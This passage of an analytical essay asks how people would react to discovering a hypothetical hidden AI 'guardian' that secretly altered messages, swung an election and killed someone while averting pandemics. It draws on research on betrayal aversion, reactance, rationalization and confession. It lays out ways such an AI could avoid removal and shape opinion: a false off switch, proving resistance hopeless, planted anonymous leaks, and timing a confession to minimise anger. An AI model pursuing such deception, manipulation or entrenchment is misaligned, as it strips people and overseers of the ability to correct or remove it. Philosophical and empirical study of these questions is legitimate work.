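The secrecy in her accounts was also brief and limited to one operation, and respondents read about its outcome after a year. The guardian hid for fifteen years and was involved in everything from private messages to a national election. An American who approves of one covert mission might have answered very differently if asked about a permanent secret government.

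Voters in her experiments could still vote against a president who had started a secret war they disliked. Approving of a successful operation therefore carried little risk, because they could withdraw their approval at the next election. Someone who approved of the guardian might worry that they could never act on a change of mind.

The second experiment comes nearest to a government overriding its citizens. Learning that more than 80% of the public opposed the intervention lowered approval by 0.31 points before people knew the outcome and by 0.18 afterward. Secrecy did not make this effect measurably worse. Governments often act against opinion polls, and the remedy is an election. The guardian interfered with that remedy, which weakens any argument from these results that people would forgive it for ignoring what voters wanted.

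Finally, Myrick told participants in the experiments whether the operation had worked, but the public would be unsure whether the guardian had succeeded. If the benefit of success shrinks in proportion to doubt, someone who is 95% sure of the record would add about 1.1 points of approval for it, against the half point that pointless secrecy takes away. Someone who is only 51% sure would add about 0.6 points, barely more than the penalty. A record that would easily outweigh the concealment if everyone believed it might therefore only just offset the concealment if the public had no better evidence than the guardian's own files.

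### When the protector does the harm

Some people might accept every figure in the record and still refuse the guardian's protection. *Betrayal aversion* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2003) describes a special reluctance to risk being harmed by something meant to protect, such as a safety device that injures its owner.

In a later experiment, described in Newsday, they asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, the first car's driver had a 2% risk of dying. The second car's driver had a 1% risk, plus a 0.01% risk of being killed by the air bag. Out of 10,000 such crashes, 200 drivers would die in the first car and 101 in the second. Most people chose the first car. When the extra 0.01% came from something other than the air bag, most chose the second. People who chose the first car to avoid the air bag risk were accepting 99 more deaths per 10,000 crashes to avoid one death of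 a kind they found intolerable.

The reaction is partly emotional, and it can weaken. In Koehler and Gershoff's five studies in *Safety First?*, more people chose the safer option when the protector failed to act rather than doing harm, when they saw the risks in a picture, or when they were choosing for somebody else. But according to Time, graphs of the risks did not remove the aversion to an air bag that might actively injure its owner.

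People show a similar reluctance when the danger comes from a person. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) asked people in six countries how high the chance of a good outcome would have to be before they took a gamble. For some, the outcome depended on chance, and for others on whether a stranger would treat them fairly, with the same payoffs and odds. People were less willing to gamble on the stranger, so they were demanding better odds to make up for the possibility of betrayal.

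Aversion to betrayal gets people killed, but *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005) defends it. The paper replies to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and accepts his general point that people often judge moral questions by rules of thumb. Its defence of the aversion is understandable, because a society in which guards never rob the people they are guarding is worth some sacrifice, and a guard who robs one household has shown that he might rob the others on the street.

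Numerically, the worked case gives people less reason for this aversion than the air bag did. The guardian killed one person and ruined forty out of some eight billion, so anyone's chance of being among them was about one in 200 million over fifteen years. Even if people counted one death caused by the guardian as equal to a thousand other deaths, the lives it saved from the pandemics would outweigh it many times over. But Koehler and Gershoff think many of the car buyers rejected the treacherous air bag outright, without weighing its harms against its benefits. Someone who reacts to the guardian this way would not be moved by learning that it had saved ten million people rather than one million.

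Nobody was relying on a secret guardian the way a driver relies on an air bag, so the sense of betrayal should be strongest about the altered messages and the election. That sense might also grow after discovery, because once people began to count on the guardian, any further harm would come from something they had decided to trust, just as with an air bag.

### Who would be persuaded, and by what

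People who mainly judge by results are probably the largest group, if Myrick's respondents are typical. They would want to know that the disasters were real and that nobody else would have stopped them. A few well-documented cases should persuade them more than a long list would, especially if independent investigators had handled the physical evidence.

People who had been close to one of the disasters could be persuaded by less evidence. An officer who remembers expecting a launch order that never arrived and a technician who knew what her laboratory was growing both have their own evidence. Their testimony might persuade others who would never believe a file from the guardian. The most useful testimony would come from people with no reason to like the guardian, such as a researcher who had lost her career but still confirmed that the virus was dangerous.

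People who suspect that the guardian is hostile would discount nearly everything it did during the hidden years. They would judge it by its record from the day of discovery onward, counting warnings that investigators could confirm and times when it told the truth despite having something to gain by lying. Even then, the game with the untrustworthy partner suggests that some people would never come to trust it.

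The record would be least likely to persuade people who object to being protected by a hidden guardian at all. A believer in self-government can agree that the guardian saved her life and still hold that it had no right to decide an election. Better proof of the record would not change her mind, because she already accepts that the guardian protected her.

The proof would also be weakest in the case of the election. Investigators can test a virus and question the officers who handled a launch order. But if the guardian swung the vote because the losing candidate would have started a war, they would have to show what he would have done in an office he never held. His supporters would be asked to accept the loss of their votes because it spared them a war they never believed he wanted.

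## What changes if the guardian cannot be removed

After somebody rigs an election, voters usually demand a new one and the removal of whoever rigged the first. People who discovered the guardian could make both demands but could not enforce them. A government could dismiss the officials behind every one of the state programs, so those cases don't directly show how people would react to a guardian they could not remove. Psychologists have studied smaller restrictions that people could not escape, and their results suggest that people accept a restriction more readily if they believe it is permanent, and that even a small hope of escape makes them angrier.

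### Where the anger went after the exposures

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on American dissidents. James Angleton, the agency's head of counterintelligence, resigned within days, and the Senate set up the Church Committee the next month. Earlier in 1974, largely because of the Tuskegee syphilis study, Congress had passed the National Research Act, which required review boards for federally funded research on people. In 1976 Jimmy Carter won the presidency after promising never to lie to voters, although that promise owed more to Watergate than to the CIA. Angry people in those years could ask for hearings, resignations, laws or a new president, and they got at least one of each.

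They often got less than they wanted. In 1980 a jury convicted two former senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorizing illegal break-ins, but President Reagan pardoned them the following spring. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. He kept his job for more than three years after Snowden's documents showed otherwise. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against a proposal to stop paying for the phone-records program. The close vote gave the program's opponents a good reason to try again, and they succeeded two years later.

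The power to dismiss officials could therefore have affected public anger in two ways. A resignation or a new law may satisfy people. But people also have a reason to stay angry when their anger could help a campaign succeed. The cases can't show which effect was larger. If the first was larger, an unremovable guardian would face more anger than the record suggests, and if the second was larger, it would face less.

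### Three guardians that nobody could force out

A guardian that cannot be removed could take several forms. Everyone might know that it is permanent. It might promise to step down if people asked. Or it might let engineers install an off switch that doesn't work, so that people wrongly believe they can remove it.

| | Could people remove it against its will? | What would people believe? |
|---|---|---|
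| State official | Yes | That they could |
| Permanent guardian | No | That they could not |
| Guardian that would step down if asked | No | That they could, if they trusted its promise |
| Guardian with a false off switch | No | That they could |

People's anger would depend on whether they believed they could remove the guardian, but on one influential account of freedom, whether they were free would depend on whether they actually could.

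The guardian that would step down if asked seems the easiest to accept, but someone has to decide what counts as a request. If 51% of the world voted to dismiss it and 49% wanted to keep its protection, the guardian would have to choose whose wishes to follow, and it has already overruled one electorate. The false switch might keep the public calmest for a while. People would hold hearings, write rules for using the switch and feel back in charge. But they would be living under a second deception, and if they discovered it, they would have much less reason to forgive it than the first.

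### What removal would cost

The public rarely noticed any loss when a government closed a state program. But if the guardian's record is genuine, removing it would leave people without its protection in the next engineered pandemic.

Some invented numbers show how hard the choice would be. The guardian stopped three disasters in fifteen years, or one every five years. Suppose each would have killed 100 million people and nobody else would have stopped them. Losing the guardian would then cost about 200 million lives over a decade. Now suppose someone thinks there is a probability *q* that the guardian is hostile and will kill all eight billion people within that decade. Removing it saves lives on average if

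*q* × 8 billion > (1 − *q*) × 200 million

which is true whenever *q* is above about 2.4%. Many people who had just learned of a fifteen-year deception would put the probability higher than that, so a simple count of lives seems to favor removal.

The count assumes that removal would work equally well on either kind of guardian, but a well-meaning guardian might step aside, while a hostile one would resist. Suppose an attempt always succeeded against a well-meaning guardian but only one time in a hundred against a hostile one. Successful attempts would then mostly remove a guardian that people should have kept, so *q* would have to be above about 71% before an attempt was worth making.

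People might try to remove only some of the guardian's powers, for instance by letting it watch laboratories but forbidding it to interfere in elections. A legislature can do this to an agency by cutting its budget or repealing a power. But the guardian could still swing an election, so the arrangement would again depend on its promise not to.

### Two opposite predictions

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or fear losing it, want it more and push back against whoever threatens it. He called this reactance. In one early experiment, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes reactance as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts about the restriction, and a meta-analysis of 20 studies supports this.

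On this theory the guardian should provoke strong reactance. *Don't touch that dial*, a paper on smart thermostats that change their own settings, collects earlier findings on reactance. People react more strongly when a restriction seems to come from something with a will of its own, and there is some evidence that an illegitimate demand provokes a stronger immediate response. Reactance is unlikely when people know the restriction is temporary and exceptional. The guardian plainly has a will of its own, and fifteen years is hard to present as temporary.

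The rival prediction is that people will rationalize the restriction, coming to accept it because they cannot escape it. This draws partly on cognitive dissonance theory, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have already done, and partly on system justification theory, the idea that people want to see their social order as fair. If the prediction is right, people who could never remove the guardian might find reasons to like it.

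Experiments supported both theories, and Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and resist it when it is not. Researchers had mostly studied rationalization using events that had happened or definitely would, and reactance using restrictions that people could get around, such as being denied a record they could still buy in a shop.

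In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

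Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain were more favorable to it, and those who thought it was only likely were less favorable, although the latter difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects were clearer among people who drove often, and were about equal in size (standardized coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). People who seldom drove showed neither effect.

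The students might have inferred that a law certain to pass was a good law. To rule this out, researchers told 258 Americans in a second experiment about a ban on using a cell phone while driving, in either the United States or India. If people were making that inference, the Indian ban should have changed their attitudes too, but only the American ban did. Those who expected the American ban to be certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, and those who expected it to be only likely said it mattered more. The reaction was about the same whether the ban had a small or a reasonable chance of failing.

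The last result matters most for the guardian. If a slim chance of escape is enough to provoke reactance, people would show reactance to a guardian that is almost impossible to remove, rather than accept it as they do a restriction they are sure they can't escape.

### Systems that people cannot leave

A guardian is more like a country with closed borders than a speed limit, because nobody can move out of its reach. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments on people who learn that they are stuck. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, 28 Canadian women read that moving out of Canada would become either easier or harder. They then read about gender inequality in Canada, including that men's starting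 salaries were 20% higher than women's. The women who thought leaving would be harder were less likely to blame the country's system.

Laurin's master's thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (2008), gives figures for an experiment of this design with 28 women and 26 men. On a scale from 1 to 9, women who expected to be stuck rated "genuine differences between men and women" at 5.23 as an explanation of the gap, against 3.07 for the other women. They also rated unfairness lower (5.15 against 6.43), though this difference was less certain. The men's explanations did not change, though they too believed leaving would be harder. In another experiment, with 62 women, reading that Germany was hard to leave did not make Canadian women more forgiving of inequality there.

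People in these studies excused an unfair system only if they were stuck in it and its unfairness could hurt them. Everyone living under the guardian would meet both conditions. Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018) reviewed fifteen years of this research and report that threat and dependence also lead people to defend the existing order. Someone who believes that a pandemic is coming and that only the guardian can stop it is threatened, dependent and unable to leave.

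Real repression has sometimes had the opposite effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit* notes that the Soviet Union refused exit visas to many Jewish citizens, and some of them formed dissident groups that attacked the entire system. *No Exit* suggests that some treatment may be too abhorrent for people to rationalize. Possibly, too, the dissidents never regarded their situation as permanent. They wanted something specific, other people had received it, and foreign governments were pressing Moscow to grant it.

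### When a restriction becomes real

Both sets of experiments used written announcements. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) tested whether people also adjust when a change they expected takes effect. San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more positive about it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before.

Smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, and read that a new law would ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who answered again after the ban began gave lower estimates of how much they had smoked in the banned places, as if the law had never affected them much. Those who answered again just before it began did not change their estimates. The third study, which Laurin registered in advance, found that Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably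 in the three days after his first inauguration than they had before it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the same pattern appeared among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

Laurin concludes that polls taken before a change overestimate the opposition that will follow it. Asking people today how they would feel about a guardian might therefore overestimate their opposition too. But her participants knew what was coming weeks or months in advance. People who discovered the guardian would already be living under it when they learned of it, so they would have no earlier attitude to soften.

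The size of the adjustment also varies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, while attitudes changed less after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage.

### How reliable the acceptance findings are

The laboratory samples were small. The second experiment on certain and uncertain bans divided 258 people among eight groups, about 32 in each, and effects found in groups that small often shrink in later studies. *Turning Restriction Into Change* compared voluntary and mandatory versions of an environmental initiative and found that neither mandatory version provoked significantly more reactance than the voluntary one.

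The theories behind rationalization have also been challenged. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* repeated a classic type of dissonance experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, and dissonance theory predicts that their opinion should shift more if they chose to write it. Having a choice didn't increase the shift. Attitudes changed either way, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* explains. This weakens the theory's account of why people change their minds, but it weakens the forecast less, because nobody chose the guardian.

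Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2016), in *The System Justification Conundrum*, challenge system justification theory and its claim that disadvantaged people have the strongest motive to defend the system. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports a failure to replicate a related finding, and its participants showed no general wish to defend their system. Neither paper retests Laurin's experiments, but they are a reason not to count on acceptance, even though it may happen.

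The restrictions in these studies also differ greatly from the guardian. They were modest safety rules that a legitimate government was openly considering. Laurin and her colleagues doubt that people would rationalize a change as sudden and abhorrent as the government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Learning that a machine has been choosing election winners might be similarly sudden and abhorrent.

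### Why anger would probably come first

The public would have some reason to think the guardian could be beaten, because it tried to stay hidden and failed, which shows that it makes mistakes. Engineers would disagree about whether anyone could shut it down, and no demonstration could prove that it would never happen. For at least the first months, most people would see the guardian's rule as unsettled, like the speed limit that still needed a vote.

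Attention would work in the same direction. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies when nobody had drawn their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally occupied to think about it. After the discovery, people would hear about the guardian constantly, which would make a favorable reaction less likely.

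If several attempts at removal then failed, more of the public would conclude that the guardian was permanent, and news coverage would fade. Those are the conditions in which people rationalize. The forecast based on the state programs should therefore change over time. Anger might at first match or exceed anything in the record, then fall faster than it did after Tuskegee, where people could still win an apology 25 years after the study was exposed.

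This would give a guardian that wanted public acceptance an unpleasant incentive to show convincingly that resistance was hopeless. Doing so might calm people, while hinting that a vote might one day remove it could keep them angry for years. The guardian could also try to persuade people to accept it, which raises separate problems.

### Resignation after Snowden

People can stop protesting against something they still dislike. Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable studied British reactions to the Snowden documents through focus groups and interviews with activists for *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017). Participants were uneasy about the collection of their data, but they knew little about it, felt they had no control over it and had trouble imagining an alternative. Dencik and Cable call this "surveillance realism" and argue that the muted British response showed resignation rather than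 consent.

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe a similar state in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), which concerns companies rather than governments. In a national survey they published with Michael Hennessy in 2015, 58% of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example by writing privacy policies that hardly anyone can understand. Most of the people surveyed felt powerless even though they could in principle switch to another product, an option the guardian's public would not have.

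The women in Laurin's experiments thought better of the system once they believed they were stuck in it, whereas resigned people stop expecting to change the system without thinking any better of it. Counting demonstrations would not distinguish the two groups, but resigned people would probably still distrust the guardian, avoid it where they can and support a realistic plan to remove it. The quiet after Snowden's disclosures developed in a country with elections and a free press. People living under a guardian that had already tampered with an election would have more reason to give up.

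### Why quiet is not approval

Some people would stay quiet out of fear. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he used it to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including the people who take part. In East Germany before 1989, many citizens who disliked the government praised it in public. Each could hear only what the others said, so each overestimated support for the government.

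Kuran's model gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before he will. Take ten people who all privately want the guardian gone, with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first person speaks out whatever the others do. The next two each need to see two dissenters before they join, so he protests alone, and an observer would conclude that nine people in ten are content. Now suppose nobody's opinion of the guardian changes, but one of those two becomes slightly braver and her threshold falls from 2 to 1. She joins the first dissenter, so the third person now sees two and joins as well. That brings in the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting.

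Fear would suppress criticism unusually well under the guardian because the guardian has been reading and altering private messages. East Germans could complain to a trusted friend in the kitchen, but a person who believes that the guardian hears everything may not complain to anyone or answer even an anonymous poll honestly. This would be true even if the guardian had never punished a critic, since people can't be sure that it won't. A poll showing 80% approval a year after the discovery would therefore be poor evidence that 80% of people approved.

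Any of these kinds of calm could end suddenly if removing the guardian began to look possible. Frightened people would see others speaking out, and resigned people would have a reason to hope. Even people who had sincerely come to accept the guardian might turn against it. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the Arab uprisings of 2011, suggested that citizens rationalize a regime while it feels permanent and may react against it once they learn that similar regimes have fallen. If researchers found a weakness in the guardian ten years after its discovery, attempts to remove it could be more intense than any in the first year.

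### Why a friendly ruler might still be a master

People might accept the guardian even if it has no right to rule them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence would make people unfree however well it treated them. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if humans were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow argues that humans kept by kind computers would still be pets, whereas most people who worry about this try to work out how to make the computers kind.

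His argument comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republicanism, a tradition that defines freedom as the absence of domination. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

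Governments interfere with people constantly, but Pettit argues that citizens can still be free if they can contest what the government does. Sparrow takes this to mean that the government must justify itself in terms citizens accept, and that citizens must be able to stop it if its reasons don't convince them. Their final check is their capacity to overthrow it. But by assumption, a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. People could argue with it but could not stop it, so it would dominate them.

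Sparrow argues that people would be free only if the AI were incapable of acting against human interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such an AI. He rejects three weaker safeguards. An AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. An AI that asked people what they wanted and carried it out could stop listening whenever it chose. Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone strains republican intuitions, but he holds that people would still be subject to its will, because it could harm them if it wanted to.

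By this standard, the guardian that would step down if asked dominates people just as the permanent one does. Its promise to do so makes it a better master, but people's freedom still depends on whether it keeps its word.

The hidden guardian is a worse case than the one Sparrow discusses, because for fifteen years people could not even contest its decisions. It also challenges his use of Pettit's "eyeball test," on which free people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow says the test shows whether people are dominated, assuming that they usually have an accurate sense of their relationships. Citizens in the worked case would have passed it every day while a guardian they had never heard of controlled their elections. On Pettit's definition, they had already lost their freedom before they discovered the guardian.

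The power to overthrow a government is much less reliable than Sparrow's contrast suggests, which weakens the argument. COINTELPRO went on for fifteen years even though the FBI formally answered to the Attorney General. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so the guardian may differ from the FBI only in degree. The difference would still be large, since Congress did eventually get the FBI's files.

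### Whether the same argument condemns God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) tests Sparrow's reasoning by applying it to God, another agent that nobody could overthrow. By "God", Luck means an agent at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI. God can interfere in any choice, and humans have no control over whether he does. So if people should want to be free, and freedom means having no master, they should not want God to exist. Yet plenty of people who don't believe in such a God would be glad to learn that he existed, and Luck argues that they have to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

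He looks for a difference between God and an AI that would exempt God from Sparrow's objection, and finds none in Sparrow's reasons. God's goodness is not enough, because Sparrow has already ruled out benevolence as a defense. God might consult humans, but they could not remove him or face him as equals. People regard God as an agent even though he can't want to do evil, so perhaps an AI with similar limits could also count as one.

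Luck's own solution is that people should want "optimal" freedom rather than complete freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something could still stop them when stopping them is right. He imagines a future in which humanity grows decadent and fearful and decides to destroy every alien civilization that might become a rival. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and the slaughter goes ahead. In the other, the AI can overrule people, and it stops them. The second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates humanity and the first one's does not.

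Luck supports this with the case of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, because removing that power would destroy the care and intimacy that children need. She concludes that a society should choose the least dominating way of raising children. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and he is careful not to claim that adults are like children.

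Sparrow has at least two replies. He could accept the conclusion about God, since some people find the idea of an all-powerful ruler oppressive. He could also agree that an unfree future may be better than a terrible free one. He nearly says this himself when he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Luck has shown that freedom can be worth giving up for something more important, but not that people under a good master are free or that they have lost nothing.

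The comparison with God also assumes that the guardian is good, which is what people would doubt most about it. Luck's God is good by definition, but people can only guess whether the guardian is good from its behavior, and it has killed somebody. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still not want this guardian.

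### Whether anger at the guardian would be justified

If Sparrow is right, people would have a complaint against the guardian even if it had harmed nobody and all its decisions had been wise, because it held unlimited power over them and left them no way to check it. The guardian may not be to blame for its power, since somebody else built it, and Sparrow's argument is a warning to builders. But it chose to hide for fifteen years, which denied people even the chance to object. They would be justified in feeling angry about that and also grateful to it for stopping the pandemics.

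On Luck's view, people have no reason to be angry about power alone, but each interference needs its own defense. Stopping a nuclear launch is close to his example of stopping a massacre. Interfering in the election is much harder to defend. Luck says that preventing an injustice does not always justify interfering. For example, outsiders should leave alone a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly. The guardian would have to show that the injustice it prevented by stopping the losing candidate was more serious, like a parent burning a child with a cigarette.

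Gheaus's standard is demanding too, because it requires the least dominating way to protect people. Hiding fails that requirement if the guardian could have stopped the same disasters openly, with courts reviewing what it did. Under this standard, the altered launch order is again excusable, but the fifteen years of general concealment probably are not.

Both philosophers give people grounds for anger at the concealment and the election, but they differ over a guardian that had only held power. They would also agree that the public's eventual acceptance does little to justify the guardian. Luck asks whether the interference was right, which doesn't depend on how people feel about it. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superior they cannot escape, as dogs do to the people who feed them. If people accept the guardian because they have given up hope of removing it, he could count their acceptance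 as a symptom of domination.

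## What changes if the guardian can manage its own disclosure

A guardian that nobody can remove may also be able to influence how people hear about it. The officials behind the state programs mostly could not, because most of their secrets came out through leakers, burglars and reporters. The public had heard the story from somebody else by the time officials explained themselves. For example, the NBC reporter Carl Stern saw the word "COINTELPRO" on one of the files stolen from the FBI and sued to find out what it meant. In 1973 a judge ordered the FBI to give him documents.

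A guardian could come to light in three ways. Somebody could discover it, as in the worked case. It could confess before anybody discovered it. Or it could prepare the public for years, perhaps by promoting friendly stories about machines and quietly discrediting its most likely critics, and confess once people seemed ready.

| Route | Who picks the moment | Whose account people hear first | Nearest historical cases |
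|---|---|---|---|
| Found out | The discoverer | The discoverer's | Most of the state programs |
| Confession | The guardian | The guardian's | Ultra and Gladio, in part |
| Prepared confession | The guardian | The guardian's, after it has shaped the audience | None of the cases so far |

People might not be able to tell whether the guardian revealed itself deliberately or was found by chance. If it can alter messages, it can also plant the clue that leads a researcher to it.

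### Confessing before somebody else does

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals bad news about himself before another person can. The idea comes from the courtroom. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave 257 college students one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defendant's own lawyer revealed it first. The students found the defendant more credible, and were less likely to think him guilty, when his own lawyer revealed the fact than when the prosecutor did.

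Dolnik, Case and Williams found in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* that the lawyer doesn't even have to play the bad news down. Kipling Williams, who worked on both studies, told Purdue News that the tactic works because volunteering bad news makes the lawyer and the client look honest, and because jurors assume the news can't be very bad if the lawyer is willing to mention it.

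Only the first reason would help the guardian much. Confession seems to improve people's opinion of the confessor more than their opinion of the act. Nobody is likely to decide that a death and a stolen election are minor because the guardian disclosed them itself. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, likewise found that people thought a crisis no less severe when the company broke the news itself.

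The improvement from self-disclosure is small. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024), 201 Canadian students learned about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team then took money from a banned donor. They rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9.

| How the students learned of the donation | Average trust |
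|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed it | 3.8 |
| The politician confessed | 4.8 |
| He confessed and explained why he was confessing | 5.6 |
| He confessed and explained how his team had found the problem | 5.7 |

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues combined this experiment with five others they had run, including some that had not worked on their own, for a total of 1,573 participants. Confessing still raised trust, but only slightly (the correlation was 0.13), and explaining the confession raised it further. The explanations did not make the confessor seem more competent. The benefit was about the same whether or not he had done anything to put things right, so a guardian might gain some trust by confessing even before it had compensated anyone.

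These offenses looked more accidental than deliberate. A guardian that had swung an election would have done so on purpose, so it could not plausibly explain how it came to notice what it had done. It could still explain why it was confessing. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues expect such an explanation to help even after a deliberate wrong, though they did not test this.

Other findings suggest that the gain would be smaller for the guardian. Lee found that confession worked less well on people who knew the confessor was trying to persuade them, and most people would assume this about a superintelligence that had fooled them for fifteen years. Some evidence also suggests that the tactic sways mock jurors only when they can't think hard about the case, and people would think very hard about this one. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises in Western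 and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may not be equally powerful everywhere. A guardian would be confessing to every country on the same day, so it couldn't adapt its confession to a single home market as a company can.

### Secrets that parents keep

The people in these experiments hid something to protect themselves. A closer parallel to the guardian is a parent who hides something from a child for the child's own good. Many parents who used donated sperm never told their children, and some of those children found out as adults.

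*The experiences of adolescents and adults conceived by sperm donation* (Jadva et al., 2009) surveyed 165 members of the Donor Sibling Registry, which helps donor-conceived people find their genetic relatives. Those who learned later in life that they were donor-conceived reported more negative feelings about their conception than those who learned earlier. People raised by a mother and a father were more often angry at their mother for lying to them, and their most common feeling toward their father was sympathy. People who discovered a guardian with human helpers might similarly blame some helpers and pity others.

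The survey is also confounded, because single mothers and lesbian couples had told their children earlier than heterosexual couples had. Part of the apparent effect of late telling could come from other differences between these families. People who join a registry to look for relatives may also feel more strongly about their origins than those who don't. The main comparison was between ages, so the survey is better evidence about the harm of delay than about the difference between hearing it from a parent and finding out by accident.

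Still, delay matters most for a guardian that has already waited fifteen years. Whatever it confesses now, it is like a parent telling a grown child the truth. The parents who did best told the truth while they had hardly any deception to admit, and the guardian could have done the same in its first year. People would then have had fourteen years to argue about it, make rules for it or try to stop it.

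Families also show that preparing someone for the truth doesn't have to be manipulative. Parents may start with a picture book about how some babies are made and add details as the child gets older, telling the child something true at each step. The guardian would instead withhold the truth until people's opinions had changed enough for them to take it well.

### Why a confession tends to come late

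Staying silent often preserves more trust than confessing, as long as nobody finds out. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on how people judge professors, analysts, investment funds and others who use AI at work. Participants trusted those who admitted using AI less than those who said nothing about it, even when the admission was voluntary. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Using AI for routine work is a trivial secret compared with the guardian's, and participants may have disliked the AI more than the secrecy, but the three outcomes would probably rank in the same order for the guardian.

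This order gives a concealer a poor incentive. Let *c* be the public's anger if the guardian confesses, *e* the anger if somebody finds it out, and *p* the chance that somebody will. If the guardian wants to minimize anger, it should confess only when

*c* < *p* × *e*

Suppose anger would be 6 after a confession and 8 after exposure. The guardian should then stay silent unless the chance of discovery, *p*, is above 75%. Better concealment lowers *p* and makes confession less attractive.

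Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues mention earlier research in which people found confessors more credible when nobody else was likely to have uncovered the offense. A guardian gets little credit for honesty if it confesses when investigators are about to find it, and much more if it could have stayed hidden for another century. An early confession would be better evidence of good character than anything the guardian said in it, because a guardian that cared only about its reception would not have made it. The evidence would not be conclusive, though, since a hostile AI might see this too and confess early to gain trust.

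In the worked case, the guardian has missed its chance to confess its existence. It could still disclose anything else, such as a second election, before investigators find it. But by the same reasoning, it would be tempted to admit only what they were about to discover.

### Letting out part of the secret

A guardian could reveal only part of its secret. Governments often do this through officials who won't give their names, a practice that *Unnamed but Reassuring* calls quasi-secrecy. In its experiments, messages from unnamed officials raised support more than messages from named sources did, because they reassured people that an operation was working. This held whatever the politics of the source or the reader.

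Before confessing, a guardian could use the same method. An anonymous engineer might tell a newspaper that something had stopped a pandemic in its last hours. Rumors of a second rescue might follow a year later. By the time the guardian confessed, many people would already associate it with success without having heard about the forty-one victims. The guardian would be the leaker, but from outside, the three historical routes for exposing secrets (leaks, journalists and courts) would look the same.

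The experiments concerned real governments and military force, and participants had no reason to think that the unnamed official was a machine. If they later learned that it was, they might see the reassurance as evidence of a campaign.

### How far AI can already move opinion

Nobody can measure how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but researchers have compared current systems with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on 6,923 people in the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

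| Persuader | Shift in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

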